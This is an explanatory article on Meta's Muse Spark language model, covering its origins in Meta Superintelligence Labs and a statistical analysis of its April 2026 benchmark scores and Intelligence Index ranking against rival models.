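# Muse Spark's benchmark results and its standing against rival models in April 2026

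## What was Muse Spark, and which models was it measured against?

Muse Spark is a large language model that Meta released on 8 April 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta had set up the year before to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use, which put it fourth, behind one model from each of those three companies.

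### From Llama 4 to Superintelligence Labs

Meta released its earlier models, the Llama series, for free with open weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it, which is why many developers built projects on Llama.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it was "widely panned as a dud" (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) more mildly described a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and on independent rankings. Critics also disputed Llama 4's benchmark figures. Two months after the launch, Meta still had not released the largest version, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had previewed as its most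 powerful model yet (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*).

Meta responded by bringing in new leadership. On 12 June 2025 it announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal valued Scale at over $29 billion. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Kahn. Scale's workers label images, help refine training data and test the output of AI models. Wang co-founded the company in 2016 as a 19-year-old student.

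Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the new division on 30 June in a memo that Fortune obtained and Goldman (2025) described in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Meta Superintelligence Labs combined the company's existing model, product and research teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. The memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the pay packages were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Goldman saw a risk in choosing Wang, who is not a computer scientist, to lead so many computer scientists. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but it usually means an intelligence far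 beyond that of humans in almost every field. Meta presented Muse Spark only as a first step toward it.

Meta reorganised again in March 2026, creating a separate applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer rather than to Wang. Kahn writes that many saw this as a hedge by Zuckerberg. Muse Spark, released a month later, was the most tangible product so far of all this spending, and Kahn called it a bellwether for the whole effort.

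### The model and its terms of access

Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in text before it answers. Meta's earlier models answered straight away. Muse Spark takes text and images as input and returns text. Kahn says it also produces images, but Artificial Analysis, which had early access to the model, lists text as the only output in *Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists speech as an input.

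The model has three modes. Instant gives a quick reply. In Thinking mode, the model takes "an extra few moments to reason through a prompt", according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026). Contemplating sets several agents to work on one problem in parallel and combines their answers. Users got Instant and Thinking on the first day, while Meta introduced Contemplating gradually. Artificial Analysis obtained its score of 52 with reasoning switched on, and Meta used the Thinking configuration for the capability tests in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, so these results don't show how the model performs in Instant mode.

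Meta published two posts on launch day under the same main title. The one for general readers, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), described the model as "small and fast by design". Outsiders could not check "small" because Meta did not disclose the parameter count (the number of weights), which is the usual measure of a model's size. *Life After Llama* also lists the architecture, the training data and methods, and the maximum length of an answer as undisclosed. In the technical post, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reported that its new methods could reach the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. Because this ratio is for equal ability, it does not show how much computation went into Muse Spark itself, which was far more capable than Maverick. "Small" is probably best read as a comparison with the larger Muse models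 Meta was developing.

Muse Spark was free to use on the meta.ai website and in the Meta AI app, wherever Meta offered them. Meta kept the weights closed, a first for one of its major models, and Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Meta offered an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, only to selected partners in a private preview. Kahn observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. It also made independent testing harder, since a benchmark may need thousands of automated requests. Artificial Analysis could run its tests in time for the launch because Meta had given it early access.

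Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions, and Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family. On 12 May the company began adding Muse Spark to its smart glasses and to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads. Developers had to wait for Muse Spark 1.1, which came out on 9 July as a public preview with an API, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). The April scores apply only to the original model.

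### The rivals

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* compares Muse Spark with four models from other developers. The last column of the table below gives the setting at which Meta compared each one.

| Model | Developer | Release | Setting in Meta's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | max |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026, in preview | high |
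| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | xhigh |
| Grok 4.2 | xAI | 17 February 2026 as a beta; API on 10 March | reasoning variant |

The oldest of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, had been out for about nine weeks, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database. Anthropic advertised it as better than its predecessor at planning, finding its own mistakes in code and sustaining long tasks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives a later release date for Google's model. Google released it to developers, businesses and consumers at the same time. In its own *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google stressed the model's core reasoning and called agentic work an area for further advances.

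GPT-5.4 was the newest of the four by first release. Nolan (2026) reported its launch in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*. OpenAI aimed it at professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and software, and it could operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.4 Pro, for the hardest problems, at twelve times the price per token. Google's comparable system for hard problems was Gemini Deep Think. Meta left GPT-5.4 Pro and Deep Think out of its main comparison and presented Contemplating mode as its competitor to them.

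Meta called the fourth rival "Grok 4.2", while Artificial Analysis and Google Cloud called it "Grok 4.20". Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* describes it as the flagship model of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its release date is less clear than the others. The dates in the table come from a news article titled *Grok 4.20*, while LLM Stats, a site that collects model data, dates the release of a beta reasoning version to 9 March. xAI updated the model often during these weeks, so two testers could have used slightly different versions.

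One important model, Claude Mythos Preview, was missing from the list. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, the day before Meta's launch, but did not put it on general release. On 29 May, Fortune still described Mythos in a headline as "coming soon". Artificial Analysis called Muse Spark "frontier-class", meaning that it belonged with the most capable models of the day, but the comparison included only models that outsiders could use. Muse Spark's fourth place on the index was its rank among those models.

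### What the tests consist of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare different models. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. ZeroBench, which tests reasoning about images, has only 100 main questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by a percentage point. Small gaps between models mean less on a test of that size.

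Models read and write in tokens, which are a few characters long. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so Muse Spark's input limit of 262,000 tokens is nearly 200,000 words. Developers usually pay by the token, and OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens of GPT-5.4 output. A reasoning model uses tokens for its working as well as its answer, so longer reasoning costs more and takes more time.

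Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. It ranged from "none" to "xhigh" for GPT-5.4 and can greatly affect scores. On τ²-Bench Telecom, a test in which the model handles customer-service requests from a simulated user, OpenAI reported 98.9% for GPT-5.4 at xhigh and 64.3% at none. Scores are hard to interpret without the effort setting, so rankings use names such as "GPT-5.4 (xhigh)". Meta used the highest available effort for both its own model and rival models.

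Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt. Testers often average it over repeated runs to reduce the effect of luck. Meta ran each problem 15 times on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. Pass@5 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in five attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real problems differ in difficulty, which usually makes the gain smaller, but pass@1 and pass@5 scores still can't be compared directly. Meta used pass@5 for ZeroBench and pass@2 for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, to match each benchmark's own leaderboard or competition.

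A simple program can then mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Free-form answers need more judgement, so testers commonly use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares each answer with a reference answer or a marking guide. Meta used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge for Humanity's Last Exam, following that test's official procedure. Judges make mistakes, and a different judge can give the same answers a somewhat different score.

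Muse Spark's standing was most debatable on tests of agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. OpenAI gives an example from the Toolathlon benchmark, in which the model has to read emails, extract the attached assignments, upload and grade them, and record the results in a spreadsheet. An early error can spoil every later step, and a model that answers exam questions well may still do poorly on these tasks.

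Results on agentic tests also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits (Meta calls it a "scaffold"). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Meta gave the models a single tool for running commands, on a machine with six processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Seemingly minor technical choices can shift a result by more than the gap between two competing models. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. The score rose to 74.0% after a new setting let the model receive screenshots at their original resolution.

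## What does a score of 52 on the Intelligence Index mean?

Muse Spark's 52 is a weighted average of its results on the ten evaluations in version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. The score does not mean that the model answered 52% of the questions correctly, because some of the ten results are not shares of correct answers. It was only five points below the best models in the April ranking, which scored 57.

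Artificial Analysis deliberately made the index hard. The top models had reached 73 on the previous version, according to the news site VentureBeat, and some of its tests were no longer useful for distinguishing strong models. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, and GPT-5.2 nearly 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The firm dropped both, along with the programming test LiveCodeBench, and added three harder evaluations. In January, GPT-5.2 led the new index with 51 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (49) and Gemini 3 Pro (48). Muse Spark's 52 would have put it first that month, but by April three newer models from the same companies were ahead of it.

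### The ten evaluations and their weights

Version 4.0 had four categories, and each counted for 25% of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, spreadsheets, slides and diagrams for jobs in 44 occupations | 220 tasks |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Work with a simulated customer to fix a fault in a phone service | 114 tasks |
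| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult jobs on a computer's command line | 44 tasks |
| Coding | SciCode | Write Python code for steps in scientific computing problems | 288 subproblems |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason across long documents, about 100,000 tokens per question | 100 questions |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer instead of guessing | 6,000 questions |
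| General | IFBench | Follow exact instructions about matters such as counting and formatting | 294 questions |
| Scientific Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many academic fields | 2,158 questions |
| Scientific Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 198 questions |
| Scientific Reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished, research-level physics problems | 70 problems |

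The grouping in the table is partly inferred from version 4.1, whose published weights add up to its category totals when the evaluations are sorted this way. The index was a text-only test in English, so it used only the 2,158 questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images, and Muse Spark's ability to interpret images did not raise its score.

To get the total, the firm multiplies each evaluation's score *s* by its weight *w* and adds the results:

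Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀, where the ten weights sum to 1.

Because the four categories have equal weight, this comes to the same thing as:

Index = (Agents + Coding + General + Scientific Reasoning) / 4

The index is the average of four category scores, so a four-point change in one category moves it by one point. For example, a model that scores 50 in every category has an index score of 50. If its Coding score rises to 54, its index score becomes (50 + 54 + 50 + 50) / 4, or 51.

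Among the individual evaluations, VentureBeat gives a weight only for AA-Omniscience, which counted for 12.5% of the index. Half of that weight was for accuracy and half for avoiding hallucinations, which here means wrong answers given when the model should have declined to answer. That left 12.5% for AA-LCR and IFBench together. GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench Hard each shared a category with one other test, so each must have counted for less than 25%.

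A model could also gain index points on AA-Omniscience without answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines that rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers, but this can't be right, since 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%. The figures fit if the rate covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro would then have given wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, and declined the other 6%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer questions correctly, at 43%, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 58%. If the second half of the score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, as in the current version of the index, Opus 4.5 earned about 5.3 index points from this test and Gemini 3 Pro about 4.1.

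### Terminal-Bench Hard step by step

Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors developed the original Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis took the subset labelled "hard" and removed a few tasks that had problems with outside dependencies, leaving 44. The remaining tasks include setting up a web server, modernising a program in the old language COBOL, recovering a password, installing Windows XP and playing the text adventure Zork.

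The model works on each task through a harness called Terminus 2, which is the same for every model. In each round, the model reads the current state of the terminal and plans its next series of commands. A run is limited to 100 rounds, two hours and one million input tokens, so a model that uses all 100 rounds can read an average of at most 10,000 tokens per round.

When the model finishes, automatic tests check the result. The run succeeds only if every test passes, so a nearly complete job gets no credit.

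The firm runs each task three times, for a total of 132 runs, and the score is the percentage that succeed. A model that succeeds in 60 runs scores 45.5%. One more success would raise that score by about 0.8 percentage points and the index by less than 0.2 points.

These limits could in principle lower the score of a slow but competent model. Artificial Analysis reports that they mostly cut off models stuck in a loop, and that it saw no consistent effect on performance. It still chose a replacement with more rounds and no token limit when it revised the index in June.

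### GDPval-AA step by step

GDPval-AA has no answer key. Its tasks come from GDPval, a dataset that OpenAI developed with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the model acts as a department supervisor in an electronics shop and has to turn a Word document listing the day's duties into a PDF checklist. The checklist needs space for the names of the employees assigned to each task, their initials and notes, and a manager's signature at the end.

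The model works in Stirrup, the firm's own harness, which gives it a command line and web access. It submits its files at the end of each task. Before the June revision, it had up to 100 turns per task, according to Artificial Analysis's (2026) account of version 4.1.

An LLM judge then compares two models' files for the same task, without being told which model made which, and declares a win, a loss or a tie. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro when version 4.0 began. The firm later switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because the older model was being withdrawn.

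From many such comparisons the firm calculates an Elo rating for each model, a method best known from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Under the usual Elo formula, a model that is D points ahead should win this share of the comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%.

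A model's Elo rating on GDPval-AA is converted to a percentage before it enters the index. *WorkGenesis* (2026), a paper about training AI agents for office work, gives the official formula for the later version of the test as (Elo − 500) / 2000. Version 4.0 seems to have used the same formula. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article on the launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro, lists that model at 40% on GDPval-AA and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57%. The formula converts their April ratings of 1320 and 1648 to 41% and 57%, and Muse Spark's rating of 1427 to about 46%.

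Ratings change as new models join the comparisons. Between 8 and 29 April, Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1648 to 1676, while Muse Spark fell from 1427 to 1424. The firm keeps the index stable by freezing each model's rating at the time of evaluation.

The only judge was a Google model, which might favor work that resembles its own. The April ratings show little sign of this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was 107 points behind Muse Spark. But a comparison of two models can't rule out such a bias, and the firm moved to a panel of three judges in June.

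### Fourth or fifth place

The score of 52 is independent because Artificial Analysis ran the evaluations itself, using early access to the model. Muse Spark had no public API in April, so other testers could not easily repeat the evaluations or confirm that the firm had tested the same model that was in the Meta AI app, although nothing suggests that the two differed.

In its launch article, Artificial Analysis placed Muse Spark "within the top 5 models we have benchmarked", but also put it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which would make it fourth. The discrepancy is probably due to GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis's scores from 7 June, lists that model at 53.6, above Muse Spark's 52. The copy appears to still use the version 4.0 scale, judging by its scores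 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

| Model | Index v4.0 score | More exact score in June |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 54 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 53 | not listed |
| Muse Spark | 52 | not listed |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 51.4 |

The scores of 54 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51 for GLM-5.1 are rounded from the June list. If GPT-5.3 Codex scored about the same in April, Muse Spark ranked fifth among individual models and fourth when counting only each company's best model, so "top 5" is accurate either way. The firm did not explain why it left GPT-5.3 Codex out of its "behind only" list. It may have considered the model superseded, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 a month after GPT-5.3 Codex.

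GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored only about a point below Muse Spark. Four models from four developers thus scored between 51 and 54, clearly below Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

### The margin of error

Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index by testing certain models more than ten times, according to VentureBeat. The interval describes how much a score would vary if the firm repeated the same tests.

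Claude Opus 4.6's one-point lead over Muse Spark is too small to establish that it is ahead. If "±1%" means one index point, and the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the difference could be as large as √2, or about 1.4 points. If it means 1% of the score, the margin is about half a point for each model and 0.7 for the difference. Even then, rounding leaves the size of the gap uncertain, since scores of 53 and 52 could be 52.6 and 52.4, or 53.4 and 51.6. The two models are best treated as level on this index, with Opus 4.6 slightly more likely to be ahead.

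Muse Spark's unrounded score was at most 52.5, so it was at least 4.3 points behind GPT-5.4 (56.8) and 4.7 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (57.2). Repeating the tests would be very unlikely to put it ahead of either model. The two leaders' scores were too close to show which was better.

The margin covers only chance variation between runs, not how the ranking would change with different tests, weights or judges. These choices could matter more than chance for models with uneven abilities. Suppose one model leads another by eight points in Agents, trails it by eight in Scientific Reasoning and matches it in the other categories. They tie when the categories have equal weight. Raising Agents to 35% and cutting Scientific Reasoning to 15% would put the first model 1.6 points ahead.

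### The jump from Llama 4

Meta's previous models scored far lower, with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 13 for Llama 4 Scout. Artificial Analysis described these as scores "at the time of their release", but version 4.0 of the index did not exist in April 2025. The scores appear to come from the newer version, because MEO Advisors lists Maverick at 18.4 and Scout at 13.5 alongside the 2026 models. That would make them comparable with Muse Spark's score, at least in terms of index version.

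Muse Spark scored 34 points higher than Maverick. The scale's zero point is partly arbitrary, so a score nearly three times as high doesn't mean Muse Spark is nearly three times as capable. On GDPval-AA, for example, Maverick had an Elo rating of 434, below the 500 that the conversion formula treats as zero.

Muse Spark scored 34 points higher than Maverick partly because it was a better model and partly because it was Meta's first to reason before answering. Other companies already had reasoning models when Llama 4 came out, so some of the gain came from Meta adopting its rivals' method.

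It is hard to say how large that part was, because the effect of reasoning varies greatly between models. In the Artificial Analysis ratings for GDPval-AA on 29 April, GPT-5.4 was rated 1674 with reasoning at xhigh and 1342 without it, a difference worth about 17 percentage points on the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1619 and 1594, a difference worth about one percentage point. A score for Muse Spark in Instant mode would have allowed a fairer comparison with Maverick, but the firm's launch article gives only the score of 52.

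Much of Meta's deficit in 2025 was probably due to its lack of a reasoning model. In April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, which answered without reasoning. On the June list, o3 scored 38.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 26.3. Maverick was 20 points behind o3 but only 8 behind GPT-4.1. This comparison is rough, since o3 and GPT-4.1 differed in other ways too.

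The firm wrote that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier in a single release. Meta's deficit against the best reasoning models of the time fell from about 20 points to about 5 during a year in which the leading score rose by almost 19 points.

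## Where did Muse Spark match or beat its rivals?

Muse Spark's best results in April were on charts, health conversations and web search, and it used few tokens for its level of ability. In Meta's own figures, it ranked first on CharXiv Reasoning, HealthBench Hard and DeepSearchQA, but only its CharXiv lead was too large to be easily explained by the choice of questions. In Artificial Analysis's independent tests, it came second on images, third on Humanity's Last Exam and fifth on research-level physics.

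### How large a lead has to be

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary for this reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test with right-or-wrong answers:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If the two models' scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is:

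SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Statisticians usually call a gap clear if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by that much only about one time in 20.

On CharXiv's 1,000 questions, Muse Spark scored 86.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.8%. Their standard errors are 1.08 and 1.19 points, so the standard error of the gap is 1.61 points. Muse Spark's 3.6-point lead is about 2.2 standard errors, which is above the usual threshold of about two for a clear difference. On the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, another image test, Muse Spark was 1.9 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, which is below that threshold. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

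The table applies the same calculation to other tests and compares Muse Spark with the best-scoring of its main rivals.

| Test | Questions | Tester | Muse Spark | Best rival | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | 1,000 | Meta | 86.4 | GPT-5.4, 82.8 | +3.6 | 2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | Meta | 42.8 | GPT-5.4, 40.1 | +2.7 | 1.2 |
| SimpleVQA | 2,024 | Meta | 71.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72.4 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
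| ZeroBench | 100 | Meta | 33 | GPT-5.4, 41 | −8 | 1.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | Artificial Analysis | 80.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.4 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| MedXpertQA Multimodal | 2,000 | Meta | 78.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81.3 | −2.9 | 2.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | Artificial Analysis | 39.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44.7 | −4.8 | 3.2 |

These figures are somewhat too cautious, because the models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Comparing them question by question removes much of the noise but requires the individual answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) offers a shortcut based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the standard error of the gap in such a comparison is about the same as a single score's. By this rule, Muse Spark's lead on CharXiv is about 3 standard errors and its deficit on MMMU-Pro about 2, so Gemini was probably slightly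 better on MMMU-Pro.

But the formulas leave out other sources of error, such as an LLM judge's mistakes or the wording of the prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to CharXiv, the lead would shrink from about 3 standard errors to between 1 and 2. Meta calculated 95% confidence intervals for its safety tests by resampling the questions and the model's repeated answers 1,000 times, but it gave no margins of error in its methodology document for the launch benchmarks.

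### Images

In CharXiv Reasoning, the model answers a question about a chart from a scientific paper, often by combining several values or comparing trends. An LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, decides whether the answer matches the reference. According to VentureBeat, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3, so Muse Spark led both by a wider margin than it led GPT-5.4.

MMMU-Pro asks image-based questions from many academic subjects, each with ten possible answers. Muse Spark scored 80.5% when Artificial Analysis tested it, making it the second-best vision model the firm had tested. Meta reported a similar 80.4% for Muse Spark, but it listed Gemini at 83.9%, compared with 82.4% in the independent test. The difference is probably due to Meta's policy of using either a rival's published score or its own measurement, whichever was more favourable to the rival.

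SimpleVQA tests factual knowledge about what an image shows, with questions in English and Chinese. Muse Spark and Gemini were nearly tied, while GPT-5.4 scored 61.1 and Grok 4.2 scored 57.4. Muse Spark's ten-point lead over GPT-5.4 is far too large to be sampling error. On ZeroBench, GPT-5.4 scored 41, Muse Spark 33 and Gemini 29, but the test has only 100 questions, too few to rank these three models reliably.

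Muse Spark was close to Gemini on these image tests, and it beat GPT-5.4 on CharXiv and SimpleVQA but not on ZeroBench. It also beat Claude Opus 4.6 on charts, although the two models were level on the text-only Intelligence Index, so the index would have been a poor guide for someone choosing between them for chart analysis.

### Health

HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of realistic health conversations. The model writes a reply, and an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in Meta's test) grades it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. A reply can earn partial credit.

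Muse Spark scored 42.8, clearly ahead of Gemini's 20.6 and Opus 4.6's 14.8. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was much smaller, and Kahn rightly described Muse Spark as only "slightly better". The table lists that lead as 1.2 standard errors, but this is a rough figure because the formula assumes each answer is either right or wrong. Miller notes that the formula tends to overstate the error when a test gives partial credit. Muse Spark may well have been better than GPT-5.4, but this result doesn't establish it.

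Muse Spark's 42.8 was not a record, since a chart from OpenAI shows a score of 46.2 for GPT-5-thinking, a model from 2025. The two companies may have run the test differently, but Muse Spark ranked first only among the models in Meta's comparison. GPT-5.4 apparently did worse on this test than its predecessor, which made first place easier to reach.

Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to curate training data for health questions, aiming to make replies more factual and complete. This probably helped Muse Spark on HealthBench, which scores replies against physicians' criteria. Meta did not report how the model performed without the data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

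The ranking was different on a second medical test, MedXpertQA Multimodal, which has 2,000 multiple-choice questions with clinical images such as X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. Gemini led clearly with 81.3, and Muse Spark came second with 78.4. GPT-5.4 scored 77.1, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab*, which reproduces part of Meta's table. That is about one standard error below Muse Spark, so the two were nearly tied. Grok 4.2 and Opus 4.6 were far behind, at 65.8 and 64.8.

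Gemini's results suggest that the two tests measure quite different things. Gemini answered medical exam questions so well that its low score on HealthBench Hard probably has more to do with what it included in its replies than with a lack of medical knowledge. Muse Spark did well on both tests, and in that sense its health results were the most consistent of the group. But its large lead over Gemini was in writing replies that met the physicians' criteria, not in medical knowledge generally.

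### Search and factual questions

DeepSearchQA tests whether a model can find a complete list of answers on the web. The model gets tools to search, open pages and find text in them, and Meta used the same search engine for every model it tested. An LLM judge compares the model's list with the correct one and calculates an F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong items:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

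Precision is the share of the items the model returns that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model found. Suppose the correct list has ten items and the model returns eight, six of them correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is about 67%.

Muse Spark scored 74.8 on DeepSearchQA, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.7 and Opus 4.6, which *Life After Llama* lists at 73.7. The 1.1-point lead over Opus is best treated as a tie, because a small revision could erase it. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* stated that fixes to grading and infrastructure had slightly changed some of its DeepSearchQA results, including Gemini's. First place also means less here than on the other tests because VibeCodeHQ lists no score for GPT-5.4.

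The result was soon out of date. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that by October, a much smaller model that could run on a user's own device scored 75.3 on DeepSearchQA at its highest effort setting, although the test conditions may have differed.

Muse Spark also did well on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that Meta used in its safety report to measure hallucination. It scored 70.8, behind Gemini's 78.0 but about 20 points ahead of Opus 4.6 (51.0) and GPT-5.4 (47.8). This was one of its largest leads over those two models, but launch coverage couldn't include the result because Meta published the report almost three weeks later.

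### Expert-level reasoning

On Humanity's Last Exam, Muse Spark scored 39.9% in Artificial Analysis's test and GPT-5.4 scored 41.6%. The difference is about 1.1 standard errors, so the two models were close to level. Gemini was clearly ahead of Muse Spark.

Meta's own figures were higher than the independent 39.9%. VentureBeat lists them as 42.8% without tools and 50.4% with tools, and Meta reported an even higher score for Contemplating mode. Meta's test also included the questions with images, so its 42.8% is not directly comparable with the independent result.

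CritPt is much harder. Muse Spark scored 11% on its 70 physics problems, the fifth-highest score that Artificial Analysis had measured. The firm described this as substantially above Gemini 3 Flash (9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3%). But Muse Spark solved about eight problems and Gemini 3 Flash about six, a difference too small to show that Muse Spark was better than Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model in Google's range. The advantage over Sonnet 4.6, which solved about two, is more convincing but borderline, at roughly 1.9 standard errors. Muse Spark's rank matters less than its failure on almost nine out of ten problems.

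On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, according to Kahn, against 92.8% for GPT-5.4, 92.7% for Opus 4.6 and 94.3% for Gemini. The test has only 198 questions, too few to clearly separate Muse Spark from GPT-5.4 or Opus, but Gemini was probably better. Muse Spark came close to its rivals on expert-level questions but did not lead on any of these three tests.

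### Fewer tokens for a similar score

Artificial Analysis also counted the tokens each model produced while completing the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Index v4.0 score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 57 million |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 58 million |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57 | 120 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 53 | 157 million |

Muse Spark scored about the same as Opus 4.6 with 37% of the tokens. It used less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but scored about five points lower. *Life After Llama* gives slightly different token counts (59 million for Muse Spark, 116 million for GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Opus), but the ratios are similar.

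Gemini used about as many tokens as Muse Spark and scored higher, so VentureBeat was wrong to write that Muse Spark needed less than half the "thinking time" of its closest competitors. The other two rivals ran at their highest effort settings. At a lower setting, they would probably have used fewer tokens and lost some points, so the table doesn't show how the models compare at equal effort. It also doesn't show which was cheapest to run, because that depends on the price per token as well, and Meta hadn't announced one.

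Meta credits a penalty on thinking time during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good solutions. Meta did not publish the formula, but a simple version would be:

Reward = C − λT

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens in thousands, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.01, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns 0.90, and one after 4,000 tokens earns 0.96. A wrong answer after 1,000 tokens earns −0.01. Training therefore favours the shorter of two correct solutions, but a long correct solution still earns far more than a short wrong one.

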